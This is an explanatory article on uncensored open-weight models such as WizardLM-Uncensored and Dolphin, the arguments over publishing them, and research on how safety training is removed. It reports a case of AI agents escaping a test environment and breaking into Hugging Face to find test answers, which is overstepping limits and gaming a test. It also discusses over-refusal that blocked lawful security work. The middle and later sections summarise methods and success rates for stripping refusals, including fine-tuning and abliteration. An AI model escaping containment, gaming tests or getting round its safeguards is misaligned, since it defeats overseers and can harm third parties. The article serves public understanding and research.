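# Uncensored fine-tunes of open-weight models: WizardLM-Uncensored, Dolphin and the debate over them

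## What is an uncensored model, and how did Eric Hartford make his?

An uncensored model is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose maker has trained or altered it to refuse few or no requests. Most are made from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and train it further. The developer cannot correct the behaviour of copies that other people already hold, as a company can when its chatbot runs only on its own servers.

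Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text, after which it can only continue whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions. The developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of instructions paired with answers. This training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. After tens of thousands of pairs, the model responds to new instructions in the manner of the example answers. Some of those answers may be refusals. Companies such as OpenAI include refusals on purpose so that their models decline harmful requests, a practice known as safety training.

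### WizardLM-Uncensored

By spring 2023, hobbyists could choose among several open chat models, including Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, all built on Meta's base model LLaMA. Eric Hartford, a software engineer, was testing them at home and writing about them. In a March 2023 post, he described Alpaca as an effort to make LLaMA behave like ChatGPT. In April he asked Vicuna's developers for their training data because he wanted to train larger versions and add his own material.

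On 15 May 2023, Hartford published an essay, *Uncensored Models*, because many people were asking how he had made his models. These were WizardLM-Uncensored, in versions of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight), and an uncensored version of a related model, Wizard-Vicuna. *Uncensored Models* attributes the open chat models' refusals to their training data. Writing tens of thousands of good answers by hand is expensive, so developers typically collected them from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline some requests, so the new datasets included its refusals. A model trained on them learns when to refuse and even how to word the refusal. Hartford compared this to a big brother teaching a little brother.

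On this account, WizardLM's refusals were largely a by-product. Its developers did not need to decide what the model should decline, because OpenAI had in effect decided for them. Hartford calls what the model inherits "alignment", meaning the refusals and value-laden answers that a chat model learns in fine-tuning. Researchers use the word more broadly, for the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

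Hartford deleted the refusals from WizardLM's dataset of about 70,000 examples, along with any answers he considered biased, and trained the base model on the rest, a method that can be called filtered fine-tuning. To filter the data, he adapted a script that an anonymous programmer had used for similar work on Vicuna's data. He then followed the WizardLM team's published training procedure as closely as he could. The smallest model took about 26 hours to train on a rented server.

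Hartford's second criterion is much less clear than his first. He thought ChatGPT generally agreed with American popular culture and had a liberal and progressive slant. He printed an example of a refusal, but no example of a biased answer that he had removed.

The model is instructed to imagine being a spy who must send a partner the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" without attracting the attention of nearby AI systems, by hiding it in the last letters of a list of quotations about success. This is a word puzzle like those in children's activity books, but it can't be solved as set, because the message has 13 letters and the list has only five quotations, which end in s, d, l, t and e. A competent answer would point this out and might offer to write 13 new quotations with the right endings. In the dataset's answer, ChatGPT instead declines to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including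 espionage" and adds a sentence on the importance of law and ethics.

Training on this record makes the model more likely to give that reply to that instruction, but teaches it nothing about the puzzle. Since the same weights produce every answer, the effect also spreads to similar instructions, and words such as "spy" and "secret" come to trigger a stock refusal, whatever the user wants. One record among 70,000 has very little influence, but a few thousand of the same kind can cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless or legitimate requests.

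Deleting the record removes the instruction as well as the answer. Hartford did not write a better answer, so the retrained model isn't trained on this puzzle and is no better at counting letters. But this example no longer connects spies with refusal. When a user submits a similar puzzle, the model relies on its other training examples, nearly all of which show an attempt to follow the instruction. The quality of its attempt will depend on the base model and the rest of the data.

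A filter that looks for refusals removes sensible ones as well as mistaken ones, so it deletes a record in which ChatGPT declined to explain how to build a bomb along with the one about the spy. Hartford accepted this. On the download page for the versions with 7 billion or more parameters, Cognitive Computations, the group he founded, warns that an uncensored model "has no guardrails" and that users are responsible for what they do with it.

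Hartford started from LLaMA, the base model, and gave it a different second stage of training from the one WizardLM had received, rather than removing the safety training from an already trained model. Other people later developed ways to modify finished models directly. One of these, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to refusal.

Cognitive Computations describes the aim of the filtered model as a WizardLM without built-in alignment, so that others can add alignment "of any sort" separately, for instance as a small set of extra weights. Hartford calls this composable alignment, meaning that whoever runs the model chooses its values. On 28 May 2023 he released a model with values he had chosen himself, a companion called Samantha, trained on about 6,000 conversations that he had generated with GPT-4 for around $1,000. He instructed GPT-4 to portray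 a character who believes she is sentient, declines sexual role-play and gives no advice on illegal acts, and he asked readers not to request an uncensored version. Samantha and WizardLM-Uncensored both began as LLaMA, so their differences come mostly from the second stage of training.

### Dolphin

Hartford announced Dolphin, his best-known series, on 2 July 2023. Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft had recently described Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model built on LLaMA. They took tasks from FLAN v2, a large public collection, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answer them with explanations, so that a small model could learn from the reasoning as well as the result. Hartford wrote in *Dolphin* that he expected Microsoft to publish the model but perhaps not the data, so he and a group of open-source developers rebuilt the dataset.

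Their version contained about 1 million FLAN tasks with answers from GPT-4 and about 3.5 million with answers from GPT-3.5. They followed Orca's mixture of tasks, except that they removed duplicates and included all 75,000 examples with step-by-step reasoning, where the Orca team had used a sample. Every answer came from an OpenAI model, which raised the same difficulty Hartford had described in May, and the group again filtered the data for "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias". They planned to train six base models of between 7 and 65 billion parameters. The dataset's licence allowed commercial use, but Meta's terms still prohibited it for any Dolphin built on the first LLaMA.

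Training on millions of examples costs far more than training on 70,000, and the money came from venture capital. On 30 August 2023, *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) announced a grant programme at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. The firm would take no stake in return, and Bornstein and Radovanovic listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of work they valued. The following week, 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* identified Hartford as a recipient. He told the reporter that the firm had "paid for the required compute" and had no control over the project. Its only condition was that it could decide whether he should thank it when he released the model. The firm did not disclose the amount.

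In November 2023 Hartford called the first Dolphin model, dolphin-13b, "a flop" and said he had decided to buy computing hardware for the next attempt instead of renting it. He was assembling a cluster of eight servers in his garage at the time. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model on 8 December 2023, and Hartford started training a Dolphin version the next day. He filtered out refusals as before and added a new set of programming examples.

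Dolphin 3.0 took much longer. Hartford was already preparing its data in December 2023, but the model cannot have been released before the end of December 2024, because its makers processed part of the data with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that only came out then. On the page for Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford shares the credit with Ben Gitter and a contributor known as BlouseJury, and the base model is Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The presentation is more commercial than in 2023. The makers address businesses that want a model whose behaviour no supplier can change without notice, and they tell the owner to set its rules in the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before each conversation.

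The best-known recent version belongs to Venice.ai, a chat service that advertises privacy and few restrictions. According to FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, which reproduces the makers' description, it was a collaborative project to create "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B", and Venice made it the default model for all its users. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, dates its catalogue entry, *Venice* (2025), to 9 July 2025, but the model may be somewhat older.

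According to OpenRouter, this edition started from Mistral's instruct model, which had already been trained for chat, whereas the original method started from a base model. The project's undated promotional paper, Dolphin's *Whitepaper · Vision*, reports that a larger Dolphin, with 405 billion parameters, also started from a model that another group had fine-tuned. The makers still remove refusals from their data, but in these cases the new training also has to override answers that the model learned earlier. Hartford's work can therefore be described as retraining a base model for WizardLM-Uncensored and the early Dolphins, but not for the whole series.

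A group called dphn now publishes Dolphin. Cognitive Computations has become Quixi AI, which describes itself as a group founded by Hartford and directs visitors to dphn for the Dolphin models. It also offers several large public datasets that Hartford has labeled so that other people can filter them themselves. In May 2026 Hartford announced a new programming language, introducing himself as the creator of Dolphin and Samantha and as an "AI Scientist" after 25 years in software engineering. As of December 2026, his newest post is about restrictions in the software that controls NVIDIA's processors. It is unclear whether he still works on Dolphin.

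### What the filter left behind

On 3 June 2023, less than three weeks after the essay, Hartford reported that two of his newer models "were still refusing" although he had trained them on data without refusals. One was a 30-billion-parameter Wizard-Vicuna, and the other was built on Falcon, a base model unrelated to LLaMA. He concluded that a base model must form its own opinions from the large amount of human writing it is trained on.

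That is plausible, since books and websites are full of people who decline requests or object to them on moral grounds. But it was a guess. The script may well have missed some refusals, and Hartford did not test which explanation was right. He did build a small dataset to draw out and compare the opinions of different base models, and published the replies of one model trained on it, which criticised capitalism and defended the rights of sexual minorities. These replies are weak evidence about what LLaMA contained beforehand, because the dataset had taught the model to present itself as a person with feelings and included an interview with a Google chatbot about whether that chatbot was sentient.

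The problem came back with Mixtral. A reader commented on Hartford's December 2023 post, *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, that the model had declined a test question about getting away with murder. Hartford answered that the data contained no refusals but that the base model "still has it's opinions", and recommended a system prompt he had written to make the model more compliant. The reader replied that he was already using it.

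Dolphin's current makers have a different explanation. In the promotional paper, they claim that since Llama 2, developers have trained even base models to refuse certain requests, and that the first LLaMA did not have this tendency. They offer no evidence, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Hartford's report, because both of the models that puzzled him in June 2023 predate Llama 2.

Outside tests from the period are few and informal. For a September 2023 article, 404 Media asked ChatGPT, a 7-billion-parameter Dolphin built on Llama 2, and the smallest WizardLM-Uncensored a handful of questions. ChatGPT declined to answer them. Asked about suicide, Dolphin first gave a warning and a crisis line number, then complied when the reporter insisted. Asked for a plan to round up the Jews of the United States, it explained what was wrong with the question, but again complied when pressed. WizardLM-Uncensored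 answered that question with suggestions for detaining and deporting undocumented immigrants. Asked about a supposed link between race and intelligence, WizardLM-Uncensored answered that there was "some evidence", while Dolphin called such claims myths.

A few conversations cannot establish how often either model behaves this way, but they show that a model can lose the habit of refusing and keep many of the attitudes that usually go with it. They also show that these attitudes may give little protection against a user who asks twice. The later versions appear to refuse less. In July 2025, OpenRouter (2025) advertised a refusal rate of 2.2% for the Venice edition, compared with 71% for Anthropic's Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These figures come from a seller and depend heavily on the testers' choice of requests, which the advertisement omits.

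## Should uncensored models be published?

Hartford argued that people who run a model themselves should be able to choose one without refusals. But in *Uncensored Models*, he called OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes and agreed that a popular public chatbot should resist explaining how to build bombs or cook methamphetamine. His four arguments for giving people this choice vary a good deal in strength.

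He also published objections to his own argument. For a follow-up post, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain why he was wrong and then to answer its own criticisms. He expected it to be more civil than his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery", and he judged his own argument stronger and "of course, correct". GPT-4 can argue either side on request, so its output doesn't show which side is right, but some of its objections have merit.

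### Whose values?

Hartford's first argument is that no single set of values is correct, and that even if one were, it need not be OpenAI's. He argues that cultures differ between countries and factions differ within them, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each "deserve their model". He told 404 Media that Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood should both be able to have an AI that suits them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for abliteration, similarly complained in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate.

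This is a good argument for having many models with different opinions, but a much weaker one for having models without refusals. Hartford's groups mostly agree about bombs, even though they disagree about religion and taxes. The Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood need different answers about abortion, but neither needs help with explosives, and both could use a model that declines to give it.

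The line between opinion and harm isn't always clear, though. Advice on ending a pregnancy is ordinary medical information in some countries and a criminal matter in others, so whoever decides what counts as harmful is also taking a side. On the other hand, GPT-4's rebuttal included the objection that if every interest group deserves a model, as Hartford holds, then so does a hate group. GPT-4's reply to this objection was that law enforcement should deal with extremists. But the police would first have to learn what the group was doing, and nobody else gets a record of how a model on a private computer is used.

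Part of the confusion comes from the word "censorship", which people use both for declining to help with harm and for suppressing political views. A case from 2025 illustrates the difference. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, an open-weight model that, according to The Decoder, answered questions on subjects censored in China with approved Communist Party messaging. The American search company Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its products but, eWeek reported, said it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". It trained the model further and published the resulting weights as R1 1776. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human reviewers and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer.

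One can approve of Perplexity's attempt to remove a government's restrictions on political speech and still object to a model that gives instructions for a bomb. Hartford's filter, by contrast, deleted political slant and refusals of every kind together. A test of political questions can't show whether Perplexity's training also weakened R1's refusals of dangerous requests. The case also doesn't prove that neutral values exist. Perplexity called its model unbiased and named it after the year of American independence, and a reader in Beijing might say that it had exchanged one national outlook for another. Hartford had made a similar criticism of ChatGPT.

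### Fiction, research and the Hugging Face break-in

Hartford also argued that refusals interfere with legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, and Hartford cited *Game of Thrones* as popular fiction that has many. Erotic role-play between adults is legal, and so is wanting to know how a bomb works, which he described as completely different from building one and using it.

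There was evidence at the time that chatbots refused too much. Thompson (2023) found in the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* that ChatGPT declined to describe how a woman would seduce someone, though many published novels contain such a scene. Even the volunteers behind Open Assistant, a rival open chatbot, found in early tests that their own safety system blocked some legitimate questions.

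The best recent example comes from computer security. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, including Hartford's. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

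A later article in The Stack, a technology news site, said instead that "government-imposed restrictions on cybersecurity AI" had kept Hugging Face from using Anthropic's newest models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government did use export controls in June to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards. But according to an earlier report in The Stack, by 30 June, about two weeks before the break-in, the government had lifted the controls and Anthropic had released both models again. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions only the guardrails. In a passage quoted in PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, the company's technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The account also says they refused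 "a large part" of the work.

Refusals were the immediate obstacle. Government pressure may have contributed to them, since Anthropic re-released the models with stronger safeguards and admitted it had set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless.

This partly supports Hartford, because it shows that refusals can hinder people doing urgent and lawful work. But the version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face names is the one on Z.ai's own page, and Hugging Face mentions no alteration to it, so an ordinary open-weight model was enough. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, was less guarded in an interview with Forlini: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

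The case became more complicated on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was its own agent. The company had been testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had asked them to do this, so it is hard to say whether normal refusals would have prevented it. Still, refusals obstructed the defenders in this incident, and the attacker had fewer refusals than usual.

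The usual reply to Hartford is that developers should make refusals more precise and give vetted people special access. A murder scene in a novel rarely needs a working recipe for poison, so a well-trained model could write the scene without one. After the break-in, OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access for security work through its programme for trusted defenders. Members get fewer refusals, but OpenAI's terms still prohibit them from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

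Defenders have found weaknesses in this arrangement. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that Anthropic's equivalent programme did not include Fable 5, and that Anthropic allowed access to that model only if conversations were logged and staff could review them. Many organisations could not accept this for material containing customers' data. Rob T. Lee of the training institute SANS, who co-wrote a study of the break-in, advised companies to test an open-weight model in advance rather than treat an exception process as their fallback. Greg Brockman of OpenAI acknowledged in *The Defender's Window* that, although his company had reserved its cyber capabilities for trusted defenders, other companies had since released open-weight models with similar capabilities.

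These are good reasons to keep capable open-weight models available, but they support uncensored versions only where an ordinary open model also refuses necessary work. That surely happens, though the break-in isn't an example. Hartford's case for curiosity also has a flaw, because a curious person and a bomber can type exactly the same question and an uncensored model treats both as curious. This is the reverse of the fault Hugging Face found in the guardrails, since a strict filter treats both as bombers. Role-play raises a similar problem. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, found that people used them heavily for erotic role-play and that some of it involved the sexual abuse of children.

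### "It's my computer"

Hartford's best-known argument is about ownership. He argued that his toaster, car and knife do what he wants, so an AI on his computer should answer when he asks. "I do not want it arguing with me," he wrote. He ended the essay by telling readers they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with "a knife, a car, or a lighter".

This argument has some merit. People may write almost anything in a private notebook, and it seems odd that a program on their own computer should enforce the preferences of a company in California. Running a model privately also has benefits unrelated to harm. Thompson mentions training one on personal emails without giving them to anybody.

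The comparisons are less helpful than they look. Most countries require a driver to hold a licence and insure the car, and toasters have to meet safety standards. GPT-4's defence of Hartford has the same weakness. It argued that society lets people drive and relies on rules to deal with misuse, but those rules include a test that people must pass before they drive. The knife comparison supports Hartford better because an adult can usually buy one without explanation, although a knife can't plan a crime or answer follow-up questions.

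Weidmann would reject that distinction. He said that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine", adding, "That's it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, in the newsletter Transformer). He also compared AI to a search engine when speaking to NPR, and called criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools".

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that his biggest worry about abliterated models was their tendency to encourage users. He has seen some respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and he imagined the effect on somebody with no other company. This weakens the comparison with search engines, which don't cheer on their users. The problem may not be limited to uncensored models, however, since parents have also accused mainstream chatbots of encouraging their children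 to harm themselves.

The ownership argument also doesn't address harm to other people. NPR describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a skyscraper, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls and was referred to Weidmann's tool. These are anecdotes, and the first is an anonymous boast, but the people who could be harmed by such uses never agreed to let the computer's owner decide.

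A larger gap in the argument is that it establishes at most a right to run an uncensored model, whereas Hartford published his for anyone to download. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, drew this distinction in Transformer. He said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing finished models on a mass scale without restriction went further and was "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

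Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant on the open-source side of the debate, told Thompson that writing fake news does little damage because the harm comes from distributing it. He said he could keep 10,000 fake articles on his hard drive and no one would care. If that is true of articles, it may also be true of models.

Weidmann told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will be locked in "forever". Governments and large companies can train or alter models for themselves, while a right to run an uncensored model is of little use to people who can neither make nor download one. This seems to me the strongest reply to Woodward, but Weidmann did not explain why ordinary people need a model without refusals, rather than just a capable open model, to avoid being at a disadvantage.

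Hartford compared uncensored models to the printing press and the car, and told Thompson that "nobody can stop this". He conceded that people might have delayed those inventions by "another decade or two", which matters more than he suggested, because ten years is a long time to prepare defences. Even if somebody was bound to publish such a model, it doesn't follow that any particular person should.

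### Adding the values afterwards

The last of the four arguments is technical. Hartford wrote that composable alignment has to start from a model with no values of its own: "Without an unaligned base, we have nothing to build alignment on top of."

This is wrong if taken literally. Perplexity changed the political answers of a finished model that already had values, and the Venice edition of Dolphin was also built on a model that Mistral had trained for chat. A weaker version is more plausible. New training may not fully override earlier training, so a business that wants predictable behaviour has some reason to prefer a model with less trained behaviour to override.

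There is little evidence on whether the people who deploy these models add the missing layer. One start-up sells access to a model from which it has removed the refusals. 商傳媒 (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, reports that the service still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to its website, the company also offers a separate product that lets business customers set and audit their own rules. This is close to what Hartford described, although little of the layer is built in and the customer decides on the rest.

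Dolphin's scheme, in which the operator is meant to write the model's rules in the system prompt, works best where the operator and the user are different people. A charity that runs a chatbot for the public has its own reasons to restrain it, and visitors can't remove the restraints. Hartford told 404 Media that alignment belongs "in the hands of the service providers", but someone who downloads a model to use alone has no separate service provider and can leave the rules out as easily as write them.

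### "The information is already in the base model"

Hartford also argued to 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model" and that he was only separating the alignment from the instruction training. In 2023 this was a fair point. Removing refusals from a dataset doesn't teach a model chemistry. Any dangerous information in WizardLM-Uncensored came mostly from text that Meta had collected, and much of that text was public.

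The developer of the base model made the larger decision, but Hartford's training turned that model into a convenient, though still fairly weak, assistant that answers questions. When Thompson's newspaper tested WizardLM-Uncensored, the model declined some requests, including one about building a bomb, but suggested several ways of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs.

The defence weakens as models improve, because a capable model does more than repeat what it has read. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The flaws were public, but turning them into working code takes skill, and a model that does this work for everybody changes who can carry out an attack. The same work is useful to people repairing the browser, so this doesn't settle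 whether uncensored models should be published, but an argument about information no longer addresses most of what is at stake. Developers can also change what the base model learns. NPR cites early research in which removing material on biological weapons from the training data made models less likely to give harmful answers.

Some harms, such as mass propaganda, do not depend on secret information. In July 2023 the First Amendment Coalition summarised an MSNBC article by Zeeshan Aleem that included a warning from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science. Marcus thought it would be easy to retrain an uncensored chatbot to tell a chosen story in endless variations, each sounding like a real person, so that thousands of lies a day could become billions. His warning applies to open-weight models in general, since a propagandist who retrains a model can remove its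 refusals at the same time. Kilcher's answer was that platforms such as Facebook and Twitter are responsible for stopping such material from reaching a mass audience.

Other experts are less sure what should be done. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Thompson that the concern about uncensored chatbots was "completely legitimate", but left open what the right solution would be in a society that prizes free speech. When Transformer asked Andy Arditi about abliterated models on Hugging Face, he said, "I honestly feel a bit torn." His position is more awkward than Etzioni's because his 2024 research with colleagues helped lay the scientific foundations for abliteration. That research showed developers how fragile their safety training was, but it also gave other people a way to remove it.

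## How easily is safety training removed, and how widely is it done?

Safety training is easy to remove because it changes a model's behaviour much more than its knowledge. A base model keeps the chemistry and programming it has learned when its developer trains it to refuse some requests, so anyone who can change the weights can undo the refusals without teaching the model anything new.

### Why refusals are fragile

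In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. They compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. For harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens (words or parts of words) and much less after that. The Llama 2 chat model began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

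The researchers then made the base models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". This cut the share of test requests that got harmful answers from 69% to 2% for Llama 2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. These models had received no safety training, but they had learned from their training text how a sentence with that opening usually continues. A developer can therefore get good results on a safety test by teaching a model little more than the first few words of its answers. The same weakness can also produce harmful answers. When the researchers supplied the start of one, the chat models completed it more than half the time.

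Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People don't naturally write answers that begin to explain how to commit a burglary and then stop to refuse, so the model gets almost no practice at stopping halfway. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the effect of standard safety training still typically fades by about 20 tokens into an answer.

The experiment gives some support to Hartford's guess about why two of his models still refused after he had deleted the refusals from their data. Base models have clearly learned what a refusal looks like. But finishing a refusal someone else started is different from starting one, so the experiment doesn't settle whether he was right.

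### Three ways to remove them

Filtered fine-tuning, Hartford's original method, avoids teaching the model to refuse. It requires a base model and a full set of instruction data, so it is the most laborious of the three methods. The second method is to train a finished chat model further on examples in which it complies. This needs far less data because the model can already follow instructions. The third method, abliteration, needs no further training.

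Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a small amount of further training can undo much of a model's safety training. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are private but which customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data did not prevent this. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% after ten examples and to 80% after fifty.

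They also found that harmless training can weaken refusals. After one pass through the data behind Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. A second ordinary dataset had a similar but smaller effect. A school that adapts a chat model for its pupils could therefore make it less safe without knowing it. The new training may erase some of the effects of earlier training. If refusals depend on the first few words of an answer, any training that changes how the model begins its answers could also weaken them.

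The same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported similar results for a much larger model. Llama 2-Chat 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, and Meta had worked hard on its safety. With one graphics processor and less than $200, the researchers reduced its refusal rate on 783 harmful requests from 95% to 0.6%. Its scores on two tests of general ability rose very slightly. The researchers did not release the altered model or the training data.

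The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 of computing. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Lermen and colleagues' budget also covered making the training data. The changes fitted in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone could add to their own copy of Llama 3.

### Abliteration

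The idea behind abliteration comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). A model represents a request internally as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers found that the points for harmful requests lie, on average, to one side of those for harmless requests. The line between the two averages gives a direction, and how far a point lies along it acts as a signal to refuse.

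They tested this in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the signal, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it to harmless requests, the models refused those too. One Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The second test is evidence that the signal causes refusals rather than just accompanying them.

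Abliteration makes the erasure permanent by editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce the refusal signal. It doesn't require training on harmful answers, and in Arditi and colleagues' tests it had little effect on the model's other abilities.

Editing a model to remove its safety training works better on some models than others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, edited versions of Alibaba's Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The edited Llama 2 70B complied with only 4% when run with Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and 63% without it. The prompt offers little protection in practice, since people who run a model themselves choose its system prompt.

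Later research suggests that describing refusal as "a single direction" is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble, for example, refusals of tasks the model can't do. Removing one direction leaves other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, cites evidence from Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model that no longer refuses may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

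### Does the model still work?

A model that complies with a request may still answer it badly. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, April 2026) compared weight editing of the kind Arditi and colleagues introduced with fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. Halloran works for Leidos, an American defence contractor, which funded the study. It covered three instruction-tuned chat models and three related reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. All six had between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

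Halloran gave each model 323 malicious requests before and after the changes. Weight editing reduced refusals by 74.4% in the instruction-tuned models and 29.3% in the reasoning models. Fine-tuning reduced them by 62.3% and 45.3%, respectively. These percentages are averages of each model's relative fall, not percentage-point changes, so the table shows the average refusal rates that Halloran's results imply.

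| Models | Before | After weight editing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three instruction-tuned models | 92.8% | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| Three reasoning models | 55.3% | 41.1% | 28.4% |

Weight editing reduced refusals by about 69 percentage points in the first group and only 14 in the second, the reasoning models. The smaller drop partly reflects a lower starting point, since two of the three reasoning models already refused fewer than half of the requests. The third resisted weight editing, which lowered its refusals only from 81% to 71%, but fine-tuning lowered them to 35%. Neither method was clearly better overall, as each removed more refusals on three of the six models.

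Weight editing and fine-tuning differed much more in how they affected the model's other abilities. Over seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, performance fell by an average of 2.2% after weight editing and 13.4% after fine-tuning. On the instruction-following test, Llama 3.1 dropped from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning but scored 80.3 after editing. When Halloran asked the models to summarise council meetings, fine-tuning raised the share of summaries with factual errors by an average of 41 percentage points, while weight editing lowered it by about 2.

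Halloran concludes that weight editing is the more dangerous method. This may not be true of fine-tuning in general, because the training data consisted mostly of passages from books, which are poor training material for an assistant. Lermen and colleagues' fine-tuned model showed no drop in performance on its two tests. The safer conclusion is that a person can remove most refusals from many models without making them noticeably less able, and that weight editing does this fairly reliably.

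Halloran also had the six models try to talk other models out of refusing, and all six succeeded more often after weight editing. Editing also made all six more likely to give useful answers to 1,000 requests for help with cyber attacks. One Qwen model's rate rose from 67.7% to 98.0%, while Llama 3.1's rose only from 98.1% to 98.6%, so its safety training had hardly been stopping it before. Another AI model judged these answers, and nobody carried out the attacks. The scores therefore measure how willing the models seemed and how useful their answers looked, not whether a small model can break into a real system.

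Halloran then trained the edited models on OpenHermes, a large public set of ordinary instructions, and every one of them regained some of its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found the opposite effect with harmless data. Halloran's study doesn't settle why the refusals returned. Hartford's explanation is one possibility, since other models generated the answers in OpenHermes and their refusals may be among them.

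### How many uncensored models are there?

No official list of uncensored models exists, so researchers search Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and sort the results. The AI security company 10a Labs published the most recent count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. The count leaves out WizardLM-Uncensored and the first Dolphin models because they came out before January 2024.

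Production rose sharply after Weidmann's automated abliteration tool came into use in November 2025. Before then, a person needed to understand how a model works internally to edit it. People published about 89 new originals a month before the tool and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

But the tool can't explain the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the new originals in early 2026 to it, which leaves around 155 a month from other or unidentified methods, still well above the old total. Some of these makers may have used the tool without mentioning it. New open-weight releases also gave people more models to modify. Models of Chinese origin, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and about half by 2025.

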